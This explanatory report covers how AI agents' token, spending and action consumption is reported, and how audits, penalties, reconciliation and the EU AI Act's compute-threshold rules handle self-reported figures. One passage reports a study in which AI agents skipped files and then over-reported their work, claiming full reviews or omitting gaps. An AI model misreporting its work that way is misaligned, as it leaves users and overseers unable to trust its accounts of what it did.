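# Governing AI agents' resource use when consumption data is self-reported or missing

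## What AI agents consume and who reports it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. This software, which developers call a harness, turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or placing an order, and returns the results so that the model can produce the next step. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their working time, also defines an agent as the model inside its harness.

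Agents can run for hours without supervision, and companies mostly pay for them by consumption, so whoever deploys an agent usually gives it a budget. Enforcing the budget requires a running total of what the agent has used. That total comes from a usage report, which is any statement of how much an agent consumed, regardless of who makes it. The reporting party supplies the figure, and the relying party uses it to set a budget, pay a bill or enforce a rule. The problem is that the reporting party is often the one that sends the bill or has to follow the rule.

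### Three budgets, and the tokens behind them

Agents can have three kinds of budget, and one agent may have all three. A compute budget limits tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) or chip-hours (one processor running for one hour). A spending budget limits how much money the agent spends. An action budget limits what the agent does, such as tool calls, messages and purchases. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a billing protocol in which the user signs a policy with separate limits on tokens, call attempts, retries and spending.

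The limits have to be separate because their units don't convert reliably. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran agents limited only by a cap on the number of steps and measured their spending against a dollar cap. With the most verbose models, spending overshot by up to 1,395 percent of the cap. The paper also catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets. Converting tokens to dollars is also unreliable. In a post on governing agent costs, Microsoft Azure acknowledges that its platform enforces limits in tokens while finance departments plan in dollars, and that a token quota has no stable dollar value because prices differ between models.

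Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because the harness sends the model the whole history of the task in each round. A file opened in round three, for example, is processed again in every later round. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Providers charge the most per token for output, less for fresh input, and the least for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored. In the runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed in detail, cached input still made up the largest share of the cost because there was so much of it. A usage report therefore needs accurate counts for each category of token as well as an accurate total.

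The relying party also cannot work out total consumption from the task, so someone has to measure it. Two runs on the same task differed by up to thirtyfold in tokens, and on average the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Part of the token count comes from text the customer never sees, because many models generate long working notes, made up of hidden reasoning tokens, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. The customer pays for them at the output rate, and their exact number appears only in the usage data that OpenAI returns. Anthropic also charges for reasoning as output, even when it does not return the text. In an example from a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens,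 and output tokens counted*, a model that reasons for 3,000 tokens and answers in 300 produces a charge for about 3,300, of which the customer can check only the 300. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured higher ratios in four of OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each visible one.

### One task along the chain

When a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its website, several parties handle the work. Each can produce a usage report, but only some of them measure usage.

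The harness starts every tool and sends every model call, so it can count actions first-hand, while the model only describes them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared two records of 5,851 sessions of real software work: the log, which the harness writes as each action happens, and the closing summary, which the model writes for the user. The summaries referred to about one action in eleven, so only the log is a measurement for action budgets. The harness has no such first-hand count of tokens and typically copies the number that the provider sends back with each response.

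A gateway is an intermediary server that can route, count, bill or block model calls. Du and colleagues call the company that runs it a broker. The gateway measures requests and can count the visible text that passes through it. Hidden reasoning does not pass through in readable form, so the gateway's figure for it comes from the provider, even when the dashboard shows a precise number.

The model provider runs the model and counts every token, including the hidden ones. The customer may still see two different records, since OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* help page separates activity data from cost data and directs customers to the cost data for the amounts billed. When the customer buys the model through a cloud company, the bill also differs from what the customer can count. AWS's *Extended thinking* page, on Anthropic's Claude models, states that the billed output count will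 not match the tokens in the response, because the charge covers the full reasoning and the customer receives only a summary.

The provider's systems run on chips owned by a cloud company, which may be the same firm. The cloud company can measure chip-hours and electricity, but if it only rents out machines, it has no token count of its own.

Regulators usually measure nothing themselves. They never see an individual task such as the website repair, but they receive a declaration about the model that did it. The most important figure in the declaration is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, because some laws attach duties to models above a compute threshold. The developer calculates that figure.

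A single token count can appear in the harness's log, on the gateway's dashboard and on the provider's invoice. These records can agree because they all come from one measurement. The relying party can infer from their agreement that the figure was copied correctly, but not that the original measurement was right.

### Four ways a report can fail

The simplest failure is a false report. A provider might overstate hidden reasoning tokens, deliberately or through a software fault, and the customer would have nothing to compare the figure with. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, calculate that in the setting most favourable to a dishonest provider, a bill that should be $100 could grow to about $1,569.

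Streaming is a common cause of missing usage reports, because the provider sends the answer piece by piece and the usage figure last. If the connection breaks or the user cancels, the figure may never arrive, although the provider has done the work and may charge for it. Software between the provider and the customer can also lose figures. In a post titled *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a developer who reached Google's Gemini through an interface built to imitate OpenAI's shared usage data that listed 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175, with the other 142 not itemised. Another developer's post, *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, describes a gap of 2,298 tokens out of 4,598 in a single call, which the developer attributes to an outdated client library that did not pass on the hidden count. In both cases the missing quantity could be recovered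 by subtraction, but a program that added up only the itemised fields would have put the usage far too low.

A true report attached to the wrong call or model is harder to notice. Du and colleagues give the example of a broker that holds genuine receipts for two calls and submits the first receipt twice, leaving out the second. A check that verifies each receipt separately and recomputes the total will accept the bill, because each receipt is authentic and the charges add up, even though the customer has paid twice for one call and not at all for the other. Usage can also be put in the wrong category. In a 2025 post, *Thinking Tokens Counted, but Billed as Non-Thinking*, a developer found thousands of reasoning tokens per response in the usage data, while the billing report listed all output as "non-thinking".

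Finally, an accurate report can arrive too late. Microsoft Azure's budget alerts rely on billing data, so an agent stuck in a retry loop can keep spending before an alert arrives. Azure therefore says that an agent also needs a circuit breaker. Counting tokens as each request is processed shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because the final count is available only after the response returns. Several simultaneous calls can therefore together exceed a limit that had not been reached when each one started.

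One kind of overcharging lies outside all four. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines a provider that reports every token accurately but earns more by making the model produce longer answers than the question needs. The usage report is true, prompt and correctly attached, so better measurement alone would not help the customer, who needs some estimate of how many tokens the task should have taken.

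### Who gains from which error

Errors in usage reports do not all lean the same way, and the lean depends on who reports to whom. A seller gains by over-reporting. Sun and colleagues write the seller's extra profit, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$P = (\hat{T}t + \hat{C}c) - (T\check{t} + C\check{c})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens the service used and $C$ the number of calls; $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{C}$ are the numbers it reported. The prices $t$ and $c$ correspond to the quality the seller advertised, while $\check{t}$ and $\check{c}$ correspond to the quality it delivered. Ordinary profit aside, an honest seller has $P = 0$. If a provider delivers the promised model but reports 1.3 million tokens when the model used 1 million, at 10 dollars per million, it earns 3 dollars for tokens that were never used. A broker can get a similar gain from the second bracket by billing for an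 expensive model and routing the call to a cheap one. Sun and colleagues attribute the danger to profit motives and opacity rather than malice, and the formula describes what a seller could gain by cheating without showing that any seller does.

A regulated company has the opposite incentive, to underreport. If duties begin above a certain quantity of compute, a developer near that threshold gains by reporting a figure below it. The same company can have both incentives, since it may bill customers by the token and also declare its training compute to a regulator. The two figures describe different work, so honesty about one is weak evidence of honesty about the other. A check designed to catch padded invoices would miss an understated declaration because it looks for numbers that are too high.

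Agents' reports can overstate or understate what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agents did not open all the files. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final response over-reported the work, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The summaries that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied under-reported actions. Such omissions are acceptable in a summary, but they make it useless for counting actions.

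Agents' forecasts are similarly scattered. All the models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated the tokens they would need. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, working with newer models, found that most forecasts of running time were too high, including 83 percent of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the same model estimated elapsed time afterward, it was typically off by a factor of 1.07 if its session contained timestamps, and by 5.38 once the researchers removed the time cues. The accurate estimates had depended on timestamps, and an agent's report of its own consumption is about as reliable as the records it can read.

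### What a spending cap actually caps

Even a spending cap that runs on the customer's own machines relies on the provider's usage reports, as Khan's paper shows. Before each call, the software reserves a deliberately high estimate of the cost, and it blocks the call if the reservation would exceed the budget. After the call, it records the charge the provider reports and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. If the estimates are high enough and prices don't change, total spending cannot exceed the cap.

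The guarantee also assumes that the software records a charge at least as large as the amount the provider bills, a premise Khan labels A7. Without it, the cap limits only the spending that the provider reports along the way, and the invoice can be larger. Khan points out that every client-side cost tracker relies on this premise. An operator can avoid it by never returning the unused part of a reservation, but the default estimates reserve four to six times the true cost, so most of the budget would go unused.

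Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each of several levels of under-reporting. With truthful reports, no session went over the cap. When the provider reported half the real charge, 666 sessions went over, and when it reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded the cap, by an average of 137.9 percent. The software detected none of these overruns because it had only the reported charges.

If a provider consistently overstates usage, both in the data it returns with each call and on the invoice, the cap still limits spending. But the agent stops early, so the customer gets less work for the same money.

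Remedies can be compared using a small example in which an agent has a budget of 100 dollars and makes 200 calls to a model. Usage reports come back for 190 of the calls and total 57 dollars. The other 10 calls break off midway and return no usage data. The customer's ledger shows 57 dollars spent and 43 dollars left, which is correct only if the 190 reports are accurate and the 10 interrupted calls cost nothing.

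Other fields have handled unreliable consumption figures for much longer. Metering uses an instrument to measure a flow where it reaches the customer, as an electricity meter does. A billing audit compares invoices with separate records of what the seller delivered. Emissions accounting estimates how much gas a plant or company released, using instrument readings where they exist and fuel records and prescribed figures where they do not.

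These practices, together with cryptography, suggest five positions on what the customer in the example, or a regulator who has received a declaration, should do. The relying party can accept the reports, audit them afterwards and penalise false ones. It can insist on independent metering, using an instrument the reporting party does not control. It can demand signed proof of what ran and how much it used. It can enter a high default value for each of the 10 calls that came with no usage report. Or it can choose limits that don't require usage reports.

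## The case for self-reports backed by audits and penalties

The cheapest way to rely on usage reports is to accept them, check a few afterwards and penalize false ones heavily. Model providers already count every token for billing, so nobody has to install new instruments or wait for new hardware. Whoever relies on the reports pays only for the checks, and needs very few of them if the penalty is high enough. Public health insurers and collectors of music royalties handle large sums this way, even though the parties reporting to them know far more about the amounts.

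### When a check is worth its cost

Economists call the underlying problem costly state verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a firm that alone can observe its return, and an investor who is entitled to part of that return. An audit reveals the return without error but uses up some of the money. The parties agree beforehand how much the firm will pay and which results will lead to an audit.

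The firm must owe the same payment for every return that isn't audited, because otherwise it would always claim the one with the smallest payment. Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions about risk and audit costs, the best contract requires audits only for returns below some cutoff. This looks like an ordinary loan, in which the firm either pays a fixed sum or declares that it can't and lets the lender inspect its books. It also looks like insurance with a deductible, where the customer bears small losses and the insurer investigates only large ones.

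An AI provider gains from reporting a high figure, so the cutoff is reversed for a token bill. The customer would pay a flat price for the website repair, and the provider could charge more only by opening its logs, which it would do when the extra charge exceeded the cost of the audit. Per-token billing with no prospect of an audit violates Townsend's condition, because the payment depends on a number that only the seller knows. The original cutoff applies to a regulator because developers gain from declaring low training compute, so the regulator would check declarations that fall below the threshold.

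Auditing every suspicious report is wasteful. In Townsend's example, a firm has either a good or a bad return and is audited whenever it reports a bad one. If it reports a good return as bad, it loses everything it has. The firm would therefore still tell the truth if somewhat fewer bad reports were audited, and both sides could share the savings. Random audits also make per-token billing workable again, since payment can depend on reported usage as long as any profitable lie carries enough risk.

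### How large the penalty has to be

Let $g$ be the gain from a lie, $p$ the probability of an audit, and $F$ everything the reporting party pays if the auditor catches it, including the return of the gain. The lie is worth $g - pF$ on average, so a party that cares only about average profit has no reason to lie if

$$pF \ge g$$

Suppose a provider could pad an invoice by 50 dollars and the customer audits 2 percent of invoices. To remove the expected gain from padding, the contract must require a provider who is caught to pay at least 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 dollars, made up of a 50-dollar refund and a 2,450-dollar penalty. If the contract requires only the refund, the provider still gains 49 dollars on average from each padded invoice.

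This assumes, as Townsend does, that an audit always exposes the lie. If an audit catches only a share $d$ of false reports, the condition becomes $pdF \ge g$. Deterring a 50-dollar lie then takes a penalty of 5,000 dollars if the auditor recognises half of the padded invoices, and 250,000 dollars if the auditor recognises 1 percent of them.

Penalties can also encourage a party to admit its own errors. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches violators only some of the time. They found that self-reporting saves the authority the cost of detecting those who come forward, and benefits those who come forward by replacing an uncertain sanction with a certain one. In the example above, a provider that stays silent about an error has a 2 percent chance of paying 2,500 dollars, or 50 dollars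 on average. If the contract charged slightly less than 50 dollars for a self-reported error, reporting it would be the better choice, and the customer would not have to look for that error.

That matters for AI billing because many wrong reports will come from faulty software. A provider that discovers it has charged twice for retried calls should pay less if it reports the error than if an auditor finds it. If the contract treats a volunteered correction the same as a discovered fraud, the provider has little reason to report the error.

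### How many transactions to check

A penalty works only if the auditor has a reasonable chance of finding the lie, and the sample needed for that is often small. Suppose a provider submits false figures for a share $a$ of its transactions, and a check on a false one exposes it with probability $d$. One randomly chosen transaction then exposes the provider with probability $ad$. The chance that $N$ independent checks all miss is $(1-ad)^N$. If the auditor will tolerate a miss probability $m$, the required sample is

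$$N = \frac{\ln m}{\ln(1 - ad)}$$

If a provider cheats on 10 percent of transactions and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the cheating, a perfect check needs 29 samples. A check that catches only 1 percent of false items needs about 3,000. The sample size doesn't depend on the total number of transactions, so auditing a provider with a billion calls takes no more checks than auditing one with a million.

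The second figure comes from Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, a proposed system for auditing model providers. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks the provider to prove how it produced a response only after receiving it. Assuming a detection rate of 1 percent is not too pessimistic, because the check caught as few as 1.3 percent of responses in one of the tests where the researchers ran models at lower numerical precision than advertised. It caught more than 40 percent when they substituted a smaller model. They did not test padded token counts experimentally, but argue mathematically that padding is a special case of substitution.

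An auditor must also avoid accusing honest providers, which makes dishonest ones harder to catch. Guo and colleagues would allow a provider up to three suspicious responses among 3,000 checked in a day. This lowers the chance of rejecting an honest provider to less than one in ten million, but it also lowers the guaranteed chance of catching a dishonest one that day to about 0.3. Repeating the audit daily makes up for this, because at 0.3 a day, a provider that keeps cheating has roughly 2 chances in 100,000 of escaping for 30 days.

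Persistent cheating also lowers the penalty the relying party needs. Suppose a provider pads 100 invoices by 50 dollars each, for a gain of 5,000 dollars, and the customer checks each invoice with a probability of 2 percent. The chance that at least one padded invoice is checked is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. If finding one lets the auditor reopen all the invoices, a total payment of about 5,765 dollars, or 1.15 times the gain, is enough to remove the expected profit. The payment had to be 50 times the gain when the customer treated each invoice separately. This reduction is the best argument for backing self-reports with audits and penalties, but it depends on the auditor having the right to reopen the other invoices after finding a false one.

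The share of transactions that are inflated can understate overbilling when transactions differ in size. A provider that inflates 1 percent of its calls tenfold raises its revenue by about 9 percent if the calls were originally of similar size. If an auditor selects calls with equal probability and uses a check that always detects inflation, it needs 299 samples to have a 95 percent chance of catching the provider. If it instead selects calls with probability proportional to the amount billed, about 9 percent of the samples will be inflated calls, and 32 samples are enough.

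### Matching two sets of records

Billing auditors usually begin with reconciliation, matching two separately kept records of the same transactions. Telephone companies do this when a call crosses from one network to another and one company owes the other for carrying it. Each company's equipment records the numbers, starting time and duration of the call. At the end of the billing period, the companies match their records, allowing for small differences between clocks, and resolve any discrepancies. If only one company has a record of a call, the other may have omitted it or the call may be invented. Two records of it from the same company are a duplicate, and a matched pair with different durations needs an explanation.

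The same procedure can partly resolve the earlier case of the agent that made 200 calls, 10 of which broke off without a usage report. Suppose the provider's invoice lists 199 charges. The customer matches 190 of them to completed calls in the harness's log and 7 to interrupted ones. The remaining 2 match nothing in the log, so the customer disputes them. The customer also learns that the provider charged for 7 of the interrupted calls and has not charged for the other 3.

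Matching depends on both sides recording the same identifier for each call, so a contract would have to require the provider to itemise its invoice by call and keep the items until the dispute period ends. Any broker between them would have to pass on the provider's identifiers, so that the customer could find a receipt the broker had submitted twice.

Reconciliation catches much less when the quantity itself is in dispute. Two telephone companies each time the call with their own equipment, but the harness only copies the provider's token count, so the two records would match even if the provider had padded the count.

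### Sampling and extrapolation in Medicare

When there are too many transactions to check individually, auditors check a sample and project the result onto the rest. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals and other providers based on claims they write themselves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) set out this sampling procedure for the contractors that review those claims.

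The contractor chooses a provider and a period, then lists all the payments it could sample. It studies how the amounts vary, chooses the sample's design and size, and selects payments at random. Every payment must have a known chance of selection greater than zero, though the chances need not be equal. The contractor records the random numbers it used so that someone else can draw the same sample. Reviewers then compare each selected claim with the medical records and note any overpayment, counting underpayments as negative overpayments. Finally, the contractor estimates the total overpaid in the period.

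CMS told contractors that in most cases they should demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval, which is less than the best estimate and very likely less than the true overpayment. This protects the provider from an unlucky sample, but it also reduces the amount recovered when the sample is small, because the interval is wider. The rule for missing records is much harsher. A provider that receives advance notice has 30 days to produce them, and the contractor counts any claim without records as an overpayment.

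An audit of the home health agency VNS Health illustrates the sums involved. The trade publication Home Health Line reports that federal auditors reviewed 100 claims, for which Medicare had paid $278,147, and found $12,606 in overpayments. Applying that 4.5 percent error rate directly to the roughly $191 million VNS received in the period would give about $8.7 million. The auditors requested a refund of $2,965,484, according to HHS OIG's *Recommendations Tracker*. Using a cautious lower limit would reduce the estimate, although the design of the sample may also explain some of the difference.

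Even so, 100 claims supported a demand more than 200 times as large as the errors found in them. VNS rejected the recommendations and agreed to repay only part of the $12,606, for errors in five claims. The process was also slow. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Home Health Agency Provider Compliance Audit* (2026), a summary by the US health department's inspector general, the period under review began in July 2020 and the report came out in March 2026. The recommendation to refund the money was still open in July 2026. Extrapolation can correct a bill years later, but it can't stop an agent while it is overspending.

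Congress has also restricted extrapolation. The statute, as quoted in the opinion in *Gentiva Healthcare Corporation v. Sebelius*, lets contractors extrapolate only after finding "a sustained or high level of payment error" or after documented attempts to educate the provider have failed. CMS gave an error rate of at least 50 percent in an earlier review as one example of a high level. Complaints from employees or a history of similar billing problems can also suffice. A provider with a clean history may therefore have to repay only the claims that reviewers examined, in which case the threat of extrapolation would not deter it from cheating for the first time.

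In a contract with an AI provider, the customer would need the right to pick calls at random from the invoice and see the record behind each one. The provider would have to keep those records for the whole period, and any record it failed to produce by a deadline would count as an overcharge. The contract would also have to state how the parties will calculate the error rate and that they will apply it to the entire bill. This is not worth doing for the website repair, where the reported calls cost 57 dollars in total. For a company that spends a million dollars a month on agents, several hundred checks would be a small expense.

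### Audit clauses and who pays for them

Copyright owners rely on statements from the companies that use their work, and their audit rights come with detailed terms. *Auditing payments and distributions*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), covers royalties for sound recordings. The body that collects the royalties may audit a licensee once a year. The audit can cover any of the previous three calendar years, but no calendar year may be audited twice. The collecting body must give public notice and may not pay the auditor a share of what the audit recovers. The licensee must make reasonable efforts to get relevant records from third parties. Unless the auditor suspects fraud, the licensee sees the draft findings and can correct factual mistakes.

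A licensee that has underpaid owes the missing amount with interest. The collecting body pays for the audit unless the net underpayment, after subtracting any overpayments, is 10 percent or more, in which case the licensee pays. Some earlier royalty rules set the threshold at 5 percent. In its rules for auditing cable companies' royalty statements, the U.S. Copyright Office calculates the percentage from the total royalties reported on the statements the auditor examined. If those statements report 1,000 dollars and the auditor finds 130 dollars of underpayments and 40 dollars of overpayments, the net error is 9 percent, so the copyright owner would still pay for the audit under a 10 percent rule.

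Software licences often contain similar clauses. The vendor may count how many people or machines use its product, and the customer pays the cost of the count if it has understated the number by more than an agreed percentage. With an agent's token bill, the seller reports the usage, so the buyer is the one who needs the right to inspect.

These clauses seem weak by the deterrence condition, since repayment with interest is far less than 50 times the gain. The look-back period partly makes up for this, because an auditor who comes every third year can still examine every year's records. The probability $p$ that a given year is reviewed may therefore be close to one, in which case repayment with interest removes most of the profit. If the gap between audits is longer than the look-back period, or the auditor examines only some of the records, the licensee keeps part of the gain on average.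 A licensee whose shortfall stays below 10 percent also doesn't pay for the audit.

An AI contract on this pattern would name an independent auditor who could read the hidden reasoning under a duty of confidentiality, because the provider won't want to show it to customers. It would also set how far back the auditor may look and require the provider to keep its logs for that long. Storing detailed logs could be expensive. Guo and colleagues estimate that their system has to store up to about one kilobyte per token for open models, so a billion tokens would produce up to about a terabyte. They suggest letting the provider delete the data if nobody requests an audit within a set time. An audit covering three years would probably have to rely on less detailed records, which would also prove less.

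### Where the audits fail

The most serious difficulty is finding something to compare the report with. A Medicare reviewer has the patient's medical records. The provider wrote those too, but they describe a person whom others can examine. An auditor of hidden reasoning tokens has no such record and can't predict how many tokens a task should have needed. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate the length of the reasoning of one openly available model, DeepSeek-R1. The estimates came within 25 percent of the true length in only 20 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the kind of task.

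An auditor with access to the reasoning text could count its tokens and catch a provider that had overstated the number on the invoice. The count would not expose a provider that pads the reasoning itself with repeated steps or irrelevant material, because the reported number would then be correct. In the formula, $d$ is close to zero for that kind of padding, and no affordable sample is large enough to compensate.

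Limits on penalties weaken the deterrent effect of audits. If a provider can owe at most 500 dollars and the customer audits 2 percent of invoices, the threat deters only lies worth up to 10 dollars. A 50-dollar lie still earns 40 dollars on average, and the customer would have to raise the audit rate to 10 percent to prevent it. Such limits are common because contracts often cap what a supplier can owe, a small broker may be unable to pay, and courts in many common-law countries refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the actual loss. Very large penalties would also be unfair if auditors can't distinguish a lie from a software fault. A private customer therefore has more to gain from frequent audits and the right to extrapolate from their results than from a large contractual penalty. Public authorities can rely more on penalties because a legislature can set fines well above the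 gain from lying.

The sample-size formula also fails if the reporting party can recognise an audit. A provider that identifies the auditor's account, or notices that its prompts look like tests, can report those requests honestly and cheat on the others. The value of $a$ among the audited requests is then zero, whatever it is elsewhere. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider cannot tell audits from ordinary requests. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by sampling real customers' calls after the provider has billed for them, as Medicare's contractors do with claims they have already paid. The provider could still be honest with customers who have audit rights and cheat those who don't. It could also use the 30 days before the deadline to write the records it should have kept, unless it had to fix their content in advance, for example by sending a cryptographic fingerprint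 with each response.

The auditor may be unreliable too. The royalty rule forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes a reason to exaggerate errors. An auditor chosen and paid by the company being audited has a reason to understate them. Researchers tested this in a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Sampling loses most of its advantages when a developer declares its training compute to a regulator. An invoice covers thousands of calls, and if a provider cheats regularly, a false one will eventually turn up in an auditor's sample. A declaration may contain only one total for one model, which leaves the regulator nothing to sample. The regulator then has to verify that figure well or set a penalty large enough to make up for a weak check.

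## Compute rules that rest on companies' own figures

The European Union and California both rely on AI developers' own calculations of training compute, and New York and Illinois have followed California. The EU requires developers to declare the figure if their model exceeds the EU threshold, while California does not.

### The EU threshold and the duty to notify

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, whose failures could harm public health, safety or rights on a large scale. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training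 took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. In its non-binding interpretation of the Act, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission reasons that providers allocate chips well in advance, so it expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold. Providers with lower estimates should keep tracking compute for as long as the model exists, because any further training they do on it counts towards the same total.

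The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as $2.3 \times 10^{25}$, and describe how the provider arrived at it. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, but it must supply evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission. A company that understates its compute would therefore usually file no report, and the Commission would have no document to audit.

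### Two ways to estimate training compute

The guidelines describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of chips, $L$ the length of the run in seconds, and $H$ the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. $U$ is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is

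$$25{,}000 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is nearly eight times the EU threshold, which the same chips would reach in less than 12 days.

The second method starts from the model and its training data:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens would also come to $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the full number would overstate the total.

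An outsider could learn some of these inputs. Chip makers publish peak speeds, and a cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. But utilisation and the number of training tokens come from the developer's own logs. When the Commission estimated the compute behind one published model, it took 370,000 chip-hours from the model's documentation and assumed 50 percent utilisation. With 35 percent utilisation, the estimate would have been about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP instead of $6.5 \times 10^{23}$.

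A regulator that has both calculations can compare them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement between the two methods as one possible check on a declared figure. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The comparison would expose many honest mistakes, but it would not catch a developer that understated the length of the run in one calculation and the number of tokens in the other by the same proportion.

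### What the error margin allows

Providers may choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a company estimates its training compute at $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the permitted error is $2.4 \times 10^{24}$, so the true total could be as high as $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. The company would then be over the $10^{25}$ threshold without having notified anyone, even though it had followed the guidelines on estimation. The same could happen with any estimate above about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$. Conversely, a company that reports $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ may be below the threshold.

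The presumption depends on the compute the developer actually used, so the margin does not raise the threshold. A developer that learns it has passed $10^{25}$ must notify the Commission, whatever it estimated earlier. The Commission says it allows the margin partly because compute is hard to estimate before training is complete, so an error of 30 percent should be harder to defend once the developer has logs of the finished run.

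The margin makes a deliberate understatement harder to prove. If the 25,000 chips in the example run for 12 days at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A developer that put utilisation at 31 percent would calculate $8.0 \times 10^{24}$. To treat this as more than an estimating error, the Commission would have to show that the developer knew the figure was too low or had been careless. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to document their assumptions, method and uncertainty, which would give the Commission some evidence.

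### What counts towards the total

The compute total can change by more than 30 percent depending on what the provider includes. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. A provider that builds a model by merging existing ones must also count the compute that went into those models.

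The developer must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute for text it discarded, so a developer that generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

This rule can determine whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 10 trillion generated by a model with 500 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them took $10^{25}$ FLOP. The total is therefore $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, well above the threshold, and most of it went into text that the developer discarded. If the developer had published all the generated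 text, it could have left out the compute used to generate it and reported $6 \times 10^{24}$.

Providers may also leave out compute for safety tests and for failed experiments that taught the staff something but didn't feed into the model. They don't have to count the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to train a smaller one, or of auxiliary models that score answers during training. A company would have to assign each job on its chips to one of these categories in its accounts, and a regulator who saw only the electricity use or the chip-hours couldn't tell the categories apart.

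Erben and colleagues find the Act's term "cumulative compute" hard to measure and say it needs clarification. They say the stages of development have blurred. Developers once produced most of a model's capabilities in a single large training run, but now they also use data from other models and have models generate their own practice material. Frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. The Commission's guidelines partly resolve this by treating everything the same provider does after the large training run as work on one model.

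The study recommends counting all compute that directly changes the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Much of its advice rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because few companies publish how they divide their compute. Among developers of reasoning models, the study names DeepSeek as the exception.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

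Providers of new models have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but for the first year it could not fine them for failing to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order changes or a recall. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

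The office began using the first of these powers almost at once. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August and put additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

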